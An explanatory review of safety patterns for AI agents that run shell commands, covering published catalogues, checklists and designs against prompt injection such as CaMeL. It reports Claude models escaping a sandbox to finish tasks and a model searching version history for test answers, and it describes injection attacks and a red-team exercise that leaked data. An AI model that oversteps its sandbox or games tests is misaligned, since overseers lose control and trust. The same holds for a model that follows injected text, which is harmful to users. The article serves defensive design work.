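# Safety patterns for AI agents that run shell commands: the published catalogues and how developers choose from them

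## Agents that run shell commands, and what a safety pattern is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out, and the results go back to the model. Many agents, coding assistants in particular, act through a shell, a program that takes text commands and has the operating system run them. A shell gives an agent broad power to read, change and delete files, install and start programs, and send data over a network. Safety patterns are named, reusable solutions to the problems this access creates. Each comes with a description of the situation it fits and its drawbacks. Developers use them mainly at design time, before deployment, while they can still choose the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.

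### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, it requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request, and it ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool request.

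*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model can only propose a command and that other software must execute it. This lets the developer set up the harness to refuse a command, change it or hold it for a person to review.

The output of each command enters the same prompt as the user's request, so a sentence that a stranger wrote in a file or on a web page ends up next to the user's instructions and can influence the next command.

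### How a shell differs from other tools

Bolin's list of tools for Codex includes a weather function and a shell tool. The weather function takes a latitude and longitude and returns a forecast. If the model supplies the wrong numbers, the user gets the wrong forecast. The shell tool takes a command, a working folder and a time limit, and the command can be almost anything. Xu and colleagues similarly note that OpenAI's older code interpreter runs only Python, whereas a shell can also run Go or Java programs or start a web server.

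This generality arises partly because a shell can pass the output of one command to the next. A command that searches files and a command that sends a web request are each routine, but together they can find a password and send it elsewhere. Commands can also start other programs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, gives the example `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`. Here `find` locates files and starts `rm`, which deletes them. A rule that permits `find` because it "only searches" would also permit this deletion.

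Finally, a command by default inherits all the permissions of the user account that started the agent. If a programmer starts an agent on a laptop without further precautions, the agent can read any file the programmer can read and use any access keys stored there. The operating system does not distinguish between a command the programmer typed and one a model proposed.

### Four sources of harm

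Anthropic separates an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The potential damage, called the blast radius, grows with the agent's access. Failures can start in four ways, and a threat model (a statement of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what needs protection) should consider all of them.

The simplest failure is an honest mistake. A user asks an agent to delete temporary files, the model misreads the folder layout, and the agent deletes the source code too. Anthropic expects less capable models to make such errors more often.

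Capable models can also cause problems by doing things nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox, an execution environment with limits enforced from outside, to finish a task they had been given. In another case, a model searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Neither case involved an attacker. More capable models make fewer plain errors, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways no one thought to forbid, so better models may not reduce this kind of harm.

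Users are a third source of harm. A careless user may tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it, or to bypass a check that has become annoying. A malicious user asks the agent outright to do harm. Safeguards that rely on the user's judgement are weak in these cases because that judgement has failed.

The last source is prompt injection, in which text placed in material the model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an outsider could write instructions into the README of a public project, and an agent that opens the file may act on them. Anthropic points out that this can happen even when the software connecting the agent to the project has passed its malware checks, because those checks cover the connector and not the text that arrives through it. Training reduces the problem considerably. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic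 found that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded between 5% and 6% of the time. An agent that spends all day reading untrusted input (anything an outsider could have written) gives an attacker many attempts.

Distinguishing the four causes is useful because some safeguards address only one of them. A filter for suspicious instructions in web pages does not help when an agent misreads a folder name. Other safeguards work regardless of the cause. For example, if an access key never enters the sandbox, nothing that runs there can leak it.

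### Where patterns come from

The idea of a pattern comes from architecture. In 1977 Christopher Alexander and his colleagues published *A Pattern Language*, a collection of 253 recurring solutions to problems in the design of towns, buildings and rooms, with names such as "Alcoves" and "Main entrance". *Christopher Alexander*, an introduction for software designers (Lea, 1993), divides an entry into a name, an example, the context in which the pattern applies, the problem, and the solution. The problem part describes the conflicting needs and constraints, called forces. The entries were meant for everyone involved in a building, including the people who would live in it.

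In *Using Pattern Languages for Object-Oriented Programs*, Beck and Cunningham (1987) describe giving five patterns for designing on-screen windows to a team of specialists who did not know the underlying programming system in detail. After a day of practice, the team could specify what Beck and Cunningham considered very reasonable interfaces. The trial was small and informal, but it suggested that patterns could pass on some of an expert's judgement to people without the expert's training.

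Six years later, *Design Patterns*, by Gamma, Helm and colleagues, catalogued designs for object-oriented software. They considered three parts of each entry essential: a description of the design, the problem it addresses, and the consequences of using it. Lea's outline of Alexander's entries has no separate place for consequences. Including them matters a great deal for safety, because nearly every restriction on an agent makes some legitimate task slower or impossible, and a designer cannot compare two restrictions without knowing how each one affects such tasks. Gamma and colleagues also included only designs that had been used in practice, most of them at least twice.

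Yoder and Barcalow (1997) described seven security patterns in *Architectural Patterns for Enabling Application Security*, drawn from the experience of reworking a finished financial modelling system to meet a company's security rules. One of them, Single Access Point, is to give an application only one entrance, because an application with many is hard to secure. This makes control simpler, but users lose the convenience of other entrances. The harness of a shell agent can serve as the single entrance for commands, provided the agent has no other way to act.

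In *Security Patterns*, Jafari and Rasoolzadegan (2018) define such patterns as structured solutions to recurring security problems. They found 403 relevant papers from the two decades after Yoder and Barcalow and analysed 274 of them. Patterns for AI agents are much more recent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed six patterns and illustrated them with ten case studies. The case studies are largely design exercises, so they offer less evidence of practical use than Gamma and colleagues asked for. Several other catalogues (collections of patterns in a common format) now exist for agents.

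### An example: no network access by default

Formats vary between catalogues, but most entries cover context, problem, solution and consequences in some form. A short entry for one common pattern could read as follows.

| Field | No network access by default |
|---|---|
| Context | An agent runs shell commands on a machine that holds private files or access keys. It reads some untrusted input, and most of its work needs no connection. |
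| Problem | Almost any program can open a network connection. A mistaken or manipulated agent could disclose data or disturb other systems, yet some tasks need live data or new software packages. |
| Solution | The execution environment refuses all outgoing connections. The developer puts the destinations that a task requires on an allowlist, and software outside the agent's control checks every request against that list. |
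| Consequences | Commands cannot send data to unlisted destinations, whatever prompted them. Installing packages and calling outside services fail until someone permits the destination. Each permitted destination brings back part of the risk. Local files remain open to damage. |

This is a form of egress control, which limits where data may go over the network. Xu and colleagues describe a version in OpenAI's hosted environments, where all outgoing requests pass through a proxy, an intermediary program that enforces the allowlist. The model receives only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the proxy fills in the real values for approved destinations.

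An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the first consequence in the table is valuable. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a harmful prompt, and the agent disclosed private data in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the model's defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment (egress controls and restrictions on which files the agent could read) would work in such a case.

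The allowlist needs care, however. Anthropic came to regard each entry as giving the agent access to everything the destination can do. If a listed service accepts file uploads from anyone, the agent can upload files there, even if the developer listed the service for another reason.

### Four principles from 1975

Much of the advice in agent patterns predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for designing protection into shared computers. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to Multics, an early multi-user system on which Saltzer had based five principles in 1974. Four of the eight appear often in guidance for agents.

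Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. For example, an agent that summarises a database needs to be able to read it but not write to it. The principle limits the damage from both accidents and attacks, so it is relevant to all four sources of harm.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this by considering what happens when the designer makes an error. If a developer forgets to put a harmless command on an allowlist, the agent's task stops and somebody soon complains. If the developer instead keeps a list of forbidden commands and forgets a dangerous one, the command runs and perhaps nobody notices. The network pattern above applies this principle to connections.

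Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and shell agents can easily fail to meet this requirement. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the shell tool Codex provides, while tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. A developer who controls shell commands carefully could still leave another tool with unchecked access to the same files.

Psychological acceptability means that a protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that users tend to switch off protections that burden them too much. The right design also depends on the users. A programmer can probably judge the `find` command quoted earlier, but Anthropic does not expect an office worker to do so. An approval step, where the user accepts or refuses each proposed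 action, therefore gives that worker little protection.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but complete mediation had not caught on. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, but the designer may then decide that the violation is unimportant.

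### Design time and run time

Design-time decisions determine what an agent can do, including whether it has a shell, which user account it runs under, which folders and network destinations it can reach, and which commands must wait for approval. Run-time monitoring deals with what the agent does as it works. A person may watch and interrupt it, another model may review its commands, and software may keep a log. Some patterns involve both. With an approval step, for example, the developer decides in advance which commands will pause, and the user approves or rejects each one when it comes up.

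There are good reasons to start with design time. Yoder and Barcalow warned that security is difficult to add to a finished application and can force large rewrites. Monitoring may also miss a breach. Anthropic observes that when injected text has led an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly doubted that recording breaches could replace preventing them, because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach.

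But a developer cannot settle everything in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose suitable permissions and others can check them against the code, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's issue tracker, it only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, it only needs to read the page. Permissions chosen before deployment will be too broad for many requests or too narrow for some. The developer can set an outer limit on permissions at design time, but must then decide how much to narrow it for each task and how much to leave to supervision.

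## The published catalogues and guidance

Developers can consult pattern catalogues by researchers, lists of threats and recommended practices from security organisations and government agencies, and companies' accounts of how they protect their own agents. Most recommend least privilege, isolation and human approval in some form, but they differ in how they arrange the advice, their intended readers, how closely they deal with shell commands, and how much they help developers recognise a measure that does not suit a particular agent. As of December 2026, no single document is enough for a shell agent, because the fullest pattern catalogue contains little about shells and the most detailed advice on shells comes as separate recommendations.

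### Pattern catalogues

Catalogues of patterns for building agents appeared before catalogues for securing them. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026), a framework that reviews the earlier collections, names a 2024 series of blog posts by the AI researcher Andrew Ng as one of the first attempts. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) described 18 patterns in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, based on a systematic review of research on agents. The team works at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. They analysed each pattern's context, forces and trade-offs, much as the older software catalogues did, and added a decision model for choosing among the patterns.

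However, Liu and colleagues wrote mainly to help designers build agents that pursue goals and make plans, and security was not their main focus. They worried about models that state falsehoods, reasoning that is hard to explain, and confusion over who is accountable. Their catalogue is a good example of how to present a pattern with its drawbacks, but developers will have to look elsewhere for ways to restrict what an agent can do in a shell.

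Beurer-Kellner and colleagues followed in June 2025 with a paper on one security threat, prompt injection. Its six patterns all restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted input. An appendix separately covers general best practices, such as running actions in a sandbox, tying the agent's permissions to those of its user, and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

The two groups are separate because they call for different decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that every agent should follow the best practices as far as possible. A pattern suits some agents but would make others useless, so the developer has to choose. A table in the paper matches the six patterns to ten example applications. An assistant that finds and sorts files on a user's computer could use four of the patterns, a software engineering agent could use only one, and no application could use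 all six. The table has no columns for sandboxing or confirmation.

The line between the groups is less firm than this suggests. A sandbox also solves a recurring problem at a cost, so it is a pattern too by the usual definition. Some of the case studies also show that a best practice can suit an agent badly. For the file assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider asking the user to confirm every shell command. They conclude that this would be cumbersome, that non-experts would not understand many of the commands, and that an attacker could probably disguise a harmful command as an innocent one. For an agent that queries databases, they call approval of every step impractical, because the number of requests grows with the user's questions and with each cycle of the agent. The best practices therefore apply to "every agent" only "as far as possible", and the developer still has to judge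 what is possible for a given agent.

The paper's entry for each pattern consists mostly of a description, an example and a diagram. Much of the information about drawbacks is in the case studies, which include a note on utility and another on security for each candidate design. A reader who looks up only the six entries will learn how each pattern works but miss many of its drawbacks.

Open Security Architecture's *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (February 2026) is also written as a pattern. It belongs to a community collection of security patterns and covers the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. It begins with a context, as a pattern should, and its main warning is that the attack surface includes everything the agent can access. But this one entry covers the security of such frameworks as a whole, so it cannot help a designer compare solutions.

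### Checklists by threat and by stage

Most of the remaining guidance consists of checklists. The largest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five other national cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

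The agencies begin with five classes of risk. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks only once, at start-up. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended or that an attacker manipulates. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services, which can allow one failure to spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did.

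A scenario illustrates each class. In the behaviour risks scenario, a company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies then recommend more than a hundred practices, grouped into four stages: designing, developing, deploying and operating. They say the design section is mainly for developers, the development section for developers and vendors, and the last two for vendors and operators.

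This arrangement helps a large organisation divide up the work, but it is awkward for a developer making decisions at design time. The design section has only 14 practices, which cover the material that enters the prompt, human oversight, the agent's identity and layered defences. Limits on what an agent can do come under deployment, as does isolation. The advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility comes under operation, although a developer needs that classification to decide which commands should pause for approval. Sandboxed infrastructure and credentials that expire when a job ends appear in an appendix of prerequisites. The agencies partly allow for this by suggesting that developers also consult the later sections to make sure their software can support the practices there.

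OWASP, an open community best known for its lists of security weaknesses in web applications, publishes *Agentic AI* (2025), now in version 1.1. The guide describes 17 threats, including tool misuse, privilege compromise and unexpected code execution, and is for developers, architects, test engineers and security staff. Readers answer six questions about their agent's design to find the threats that apply, then consult six "playbooks" that list measures against them.

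Each playbook divides its measures into proactive ones for prevention, reactive ones for response and detective ones for monitoring. The labels do not reliably show which measures a developer needs at design time. In the playbook on tools, OWASP lists two approval rules as reactive. One requires users to approve certain financial, medical and administrative actions, and the other requires a person to check AI-generated code before it runs with elevated privileges. Both checks have to happen before the action, so a developer has to build them in from the start.

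The same document, a threat list with checklists attached, also contains a table of ten "agentic patterns". These are kinds of agent, such as the planning agent and the hierarchical agent, not solutions to safety problems. Each has a short description and an example, and OWASP states that a detailed treatment of them is outside the document's scope.

OWASP has published several shorter or more technical companions. Its *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) offers technical recommendations for people who build and defend agents, and it covers the whole cycle of development and deployment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 list of the most critical risks for agentic applications, which more than 100 specialists helped compile. The list is also for decision-makers, who may want a starting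 point rather than a manual.

In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced a revised Top 10 for applications that use language models, based on thousands of real incidents and expert opinion. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, now ranks third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, said in the announcement that expert opinion and the incident records match most closely on this risk. The ranking is a good reason to limit an agent's access at design time, but it covers only how serious the problems are and doesn't show which safeguards work.

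OWASP also took over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which defines hooks, the points at which an agent platform lets outside software inspect or control what the agent is doing to enforce rules. A developer could write a safety policy once and apply it in several agent frameworks, but would still have to decide which rules to include.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, but caution that some existing lists, including OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for language models, may miss attacks unique to agents. They also think checking components one at a time is not enough, because risks often come from how components interact. *Agentic Design Patterns* makes a related criticism, that most of the pattern collections have no common theory to guide the analysis of a whole system.

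### NIST's controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. A control is a specific safeguard or requirement, such as limiting an account's permissions. Since 2025 NIST has been preparing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. An overlay for agents could be more precise than the other checklists, since each item would point to a control that many organisations already use.

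No such overlay exists yet. NIST published its concept paper in August 2025, proposing five use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. It hoped to issue a first public draft, for one use case, early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had an annotated outline for predictive AI and a plan for five volumes. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume on agents, which will cover single and multiple agents together, as the last to be released. NIST planned to issue drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to complete the series in 2027.

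NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as "proposed" use cases after an update on 20 October 2026 and offered no draft of either. The update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September had directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Both terms cover the same systems, and developers may find documents under either project name.

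Another NIST document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is already available but has a narrower purpose. NIST wrote it with two other US agencies, and it sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though NIST says they may also suit those who deploy such agents.

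NIST defines these incidents as ones in which an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed and that break through the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition excludes prompt injection, the only threat that the six patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address. A developer worried about both an agent that follows a stranger's instructions and an agent that escapes its sandbox to finish a task will need guidance from more than one of these sources.

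### Detail on shell commands

The agencies offer little guidance specific to shells. They recommend lists of approved tools, lists of forbidden actions and minimal privileges, and they warn that an incomplete allowlist may let an agent run commands it should not. Developers have to work out how to apply this advice to a command that can start other commands.

OWASP comes somewhat closer, with a one-sentence attack scenario in which a prompt injection leads an agent to misuse a shell tool. Its advice on sandboxes is more concrete. It recommends running the tools an agent calls in isolated containers that cannot reach sensitive system resources or the wider network, with limits on processor time, memory and system calls. It also recommends resetting or destroying the sandbox after every tool execution.

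Beurer-Kellner and colleagues devote one case study, the file assistant, to shell access. They start by giving the model an unrestricted shell, which could in principle do everything the user asks but is open to accidental deletions and prompt injection. They then consider four alternatives. Like Anthropic, they warn that limiting the agent to a command such as `find` may not be enough. This is the most careful comparison of shell agent designs among these documents, but it concerns an assistant for tidying files, and a coding agent needs much more from its shell because it has to run programs and install packages.

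NVIDIA, the chipmaker, gives the most specific instructions. It says that when an agent tries to write to a file outside its working folder, the system should block the change outright if the file configures an agent or extends what it can do, as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` do. The user may approve changes to other files. Configuration files can contain shell commands that run automatically, for example whenever the user submits a prompt, and can shape how the agent behaves in later sessions, so an attacker who alters one may gain lasting control.

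A developer can implement a rule like this in an afternoon, which is hardly true of "limit privileges to the minimum". But the rule will go out of date sooner, because when a new coding tool stores its settings under another name, someone has to add it to the list, while the general principle needs no revision.

Anthropic's article on containing Claude and the accounts of OpenAI's systems by Bolin and by Xu and colleagues are similarly detailed, but they are engineering reports on the companies' own products. They are good evidence that a measure is practical, since the company has built it and runs it, but weaker evidence that it is the best option. A company knows its own design far better than the alternatives and has an interest in presenting it well.

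The table below compares the main documents. "Poor fit" in the last column means a situation where a measure does not work or has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

| Source | Arrangement | Main audience | Detail on shell commands | Help in recognising a poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Six patterns, with best practices in an appendix | Designers, developers and decision-makers | One full case study | Notes on utility and security for each design in the case studies |
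| Liu and colleagues | 18 patterns | Designers of agents in general | Not a focus | Trade-offs for each pattern and a decision model |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Five risk classes, then four life-cycle stages | Developers, vendors and operators, by stage | Very little | Some safeguards vary with the stakes of an action |
| OWASP, *Agentic AI* | 17 threats and six playbooks | Developers, architects, testers and security staff | A one-sentence scenario and concrete sandbox advice | Questions that rule out some groups of threats |
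| NIST, agent overlays | Controls | Organisations that use agents | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| NIST, *Key Practices* | Five stages of incident management | Organisations that train or evaluate capable agents | No practice specific to shells | All ten practices are voluntary |
| NVIDIA | Separate recommendations | Developers and users of coding agents | Rules for particular kinds of file | Identifies changes for which user approval is not enough |

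### Which measures to leave out

Safeguards have drawbacks, so a developer cannot adopt every measure in these documents and would benefit from knowing which ones a given agent can do without. Several of the documents give partial guidance on this, some more directly than others, but none lists measures to omit.

Developers can use OWASP's six questions to rule out groups of threats. If an agent does not rely on stored memory or work with other agents, its developer can skip two of the six groups. The questions are less helpful with the group that matters most here, because it depends on whether the agent uses tools or system commands, and a shell agent always does. The matching playbook contains 22 measures, ranging from sandboxes to digital signatures on prompt templates, and OWASP does not rank them or say which could replace others.

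It also doesn't mention exceptions for cases where a measure would obviously cause trouble. For example, destroying the sandbox after every tool execution is sensible for an agent that runs unrelated calculations, but a coding agent may install a package with one command and need it for the next. Its developer would have to preserve some of the environment or reinstall the package each time.

In one place, OWASP does advise developers to omit a safety measure for some actions. Its playbook on human reviewers recommends approving low-risk actions automatically, without human review, and limiting the number of notifications, because people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without much thought. The developer still has to decide which actions are low-risk.

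The agencies also match some safeguards to the stakes, suggesting approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and additional approval by a person for high-stakes ones. By implication, minor actions need neither. Elsewhere they use phrases such as "where possible" without explaining what would make a measure impossible or not worthwhile. They are clearer about when to avoid agents, advising organisations to consider whether they could use a simpler solution or drop a repetitive task altogether before automating it. In their conclusion, they put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, so a developer who is unsure about a burdensome measure would presumably keep it.

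The case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are the most helpful, because each starts from a particular application and a stated attacker. In the database example, the researchers insist on a sandbox for the Python code the agent writes. They see less need for one around its database queries, because the query language is specialised and can do less harm than a general programming language, and the database has its own access controls. In another example, a shop's customer service chatbot draws its answers from the company's internal documents. The researchers consider the risk of prompt injection from these documents low, although screening could still make sense if there are too many to check by hand.

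They also show how a plausible omission can go wrong. Suppose an email assistant asks for confirmation before it sends a message, and the developer wants to skip this step for messages to colleagues in the same organisation. No data would leave the organisation, but an attacker could still use the exception to send a message that asks a colleague to approve a security-sensitive request or ignore an alert. To drop a measure safely, a developer has to consider everything an attacker could want, not only the most obvious harm.

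The longer checklists understandably leave out this kind of advice, because their authors write for thousands of organisations and cannot know which threats a particular reader faces. The authors might also share the blame if a missing item contributed to a breach, whereas an unnecessary item only wastes some readers' time.

NIST's overlays may eventually do better, because tailoring a baseline can mean removing controls that do not apply as well as adding new ones. NIST describes the overlays as an optional starting point, so organisations may depart from them, but it does not explain when they should. It could do so in the agent volume by giving a reason for each control it drops. Until that volume appears, developers have to do the tailoring themselves, starting from their own threat model and the burden each measure would place on their users.

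## Restricting what the agent can choose to do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues derive their six patterns against prompt injection from the single rule that once an agent takes in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must then lose access to any tool that could damage the system or disclose its data. Its written output must also be harmless, because a link in a reply can send private information to whoever runs the linked site.

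### Why the limit belongs in the architecture

One reason for this rule is that models remain open to injection despite their training. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a competition that tested 13 frontier models with 272,000 attacks. Every model followed some injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is a problem for a shell agent, because one successful attack may be enough to obtain an access key.

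Developers can add a second model that looks for suspicious text, so that an attacker has to deceive both models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that this helps, but they call such defences heuristic because nobody can show that they stop every attack. They point to image recognition, where researchers have not solved a similar problem after more than a decade. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model.

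A restriction in the harness does not depend on the model's judgement. For example, a harness that blocks all network commands once the model has read a web page will block them however persuasive the page is. A developer can check this restriction by reading and testing ordinary code, whereas nobody can list every sentence that might sway a model. The restriction also keeps working when the developer switches to another model.

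The guarantee covers only what untrusted input can cause, not honest mistakes or harmful requests from users, although an agent with fewer choices will usually do less damage in those cases too.

### The six patterns

The action selector is the strictest pattern. The model reads the user's request and picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance. The harness carries out the action and gives the result to the user. Nothing returns to the model, so text in the results cannot influence it. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. However, the developer has to foresee every useful action, and malicious text that a user pastes into the request could still make the model pick the wrong one.

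Plan-then-execute lets the model see results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a stated address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The hidden instruction can still change the body of the email, which depends on the calendar. The pattern also does not protect against an injection in the user's own request, because the model reads the request before it plans.

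In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools examines each document, and a second stage combines the answers. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One isolated model per file answers yes or no, and another model emails the files marked yes. The second stage can safely use a model with tools because the software passes it only a yes or no for each file. An attacker can write a malicious file that is wrongly marked as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing. The malicious file cannot affect how the agent treats other files.

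The programmer Simon Willison proposed the more general dual model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. It passes that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents. For example, the privileged model might have the quarantined model extract an email address from a document, then request a message to `$VAR`. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, fills in the address when it sends the message. An injection can still control the quarantined model's answer. If that model drafts a reply to an email, the draft could include sensitive information from the material it was given, or a misleading request to a colleague.

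Code-then-execute takes this further by having the model write a complete program before anything reads untrusted data. The program can contain loops and conditions, call tools, and send text to quarantined models. For the schedule request, it would read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result. An injection could alter the email's text here too, but because the steps are written as a program, software can trace where each value came from and block some uses of it.

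The last pattern, context minimisation, deals with injections in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions meant to obtain a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. But anything the agent keeps can still carry an injection. For example, a medical chatbot might pass a summary of the patient's symptoms to a doctor. If the summary has been manipulated, the model that later explains the diagnosis may read it. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but then the explanation cannot respond to what the patient said.

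### Five designs for a file assistant

A user asks an assistant to "find all tax-related PDF files and move them" to a folder named Taxes. An attacker wrote and named one of the PDFs on the computer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider five designs for this assistant.

With a full shell, the agent lists the PDFs, extracts their text and reads it. Once the attacker's text is in the prompt, the agent's next command could do anything the user's account permits, such as delete a folder or upload an access key.

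In the second design, the user confirms each command. The malicious file can still lead the agent to run any of those commands if the user approves that command.

The third design uses an action selector. The developer might write one action that moves PDFs containing a given word to a given folder, and the model would supply "tax" and "Taxes" without opening any files. The most the attacker can then do is get a file moved by including the word in it, as long as the action treats odd file names purely as names. But the search would miss a scanned return that never uses the word "tax" and would collect a novel about a tax inspector. This design mostly gives up the ability to recognise what a document is about, which was the reason for using a language model.

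Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to `find` and `mv`, the command that moves files, before it reads anything. The malicious file can no longer cause an upload through a web command. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that these two commands are enough to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. This is possible because the plan fixes the commands but not the files they apply to. Fixing the files in advance would prevent it, but the assistant cannot know which files concern tax until something has read them.

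The fifth design solves this with a controller that sends each PDF to an isolated model and receives only a yes or no. The controller then moves the files marked yes without reading any of them. The attacker's text can change only the answer for its own file, so the worst result is one unwanted document in the Taxes folder or one missing from it. The controller must not read the file names either, since the attacker can write instructions there. The harness could refer to the files by number instead.

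This protection requires at least one model call for each file, and it works only when the task can be split cleanly into separate parts. Sorting a downloads folder fits because each model can choose from a fixed list of categories. Renaming songs by artist and title is harder because the answers are free text. The software would have to pass each title to the renaming command without showing it to the controller, and make sure the shell could not interpret part of the title as another command.

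### Three designs for a coding agent

A coding assistant that reads online documentation, installs packages and publishes changes is much harder to divide in this way. Documentation or code from a stranger could lead it to write insecure code, import a malicious package or leak data in a published change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three designs and find that each seriously reduces the assistant's usefulness.

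If the user must confirm every sensitive action, the assistant no longer automates much of the work. Confirming actions also doesn't prevent harmful changes to the code itself, which may cause damage only when the user later runs the program.

The second design restricts the assistant to trusted sources of documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. Its safety depends on how well the developer chooses them. But the assistant may be unable to help with little-known libraries whose documentation is not among the trusted sources, and those are probably where a programmer would want help most.

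The researchers consider the third design the safest. A quarantined model reads the outside material and converts it into a strictly formatted description of a library's functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive this conversion. But the coding model receives no explanations or examples, so it may have a function listed without any indication of when to use it.

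Even this design would not let an agent fix a bug that a stranger has reported, because the privileged model cannot read the report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) note in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that the model would have to guess the problem, possibly among thousands of files. They let the quarantined model pass on whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. For a bug report, these could be the file, the line number and the type of bug. They also limit how many values it can pass, because an attacker might otherwise encode a message in a long series of numbers.

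In Jacob and colleagues' three case studies, which also cover shopping and scheduling agents, no injections succeeded and the agents remained useful. A false report could still send the agent to the wrong file. Their threat model excludes such misleading information because it does not replace the agent's task with another.

### CaMeL and its successors

The best-known implementation of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a named employee. The privileged model receives only the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The program fetches the notes, has a quarantined model summarise them and calls the email tool.

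The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, a record of its sources and a list of who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The summary inherits both labels from the notes. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient against the list of readers. An injection in the notes cannot add a second email to the program. If the quarantined model returns a false address, the interpreter can refuse to send private notes there.

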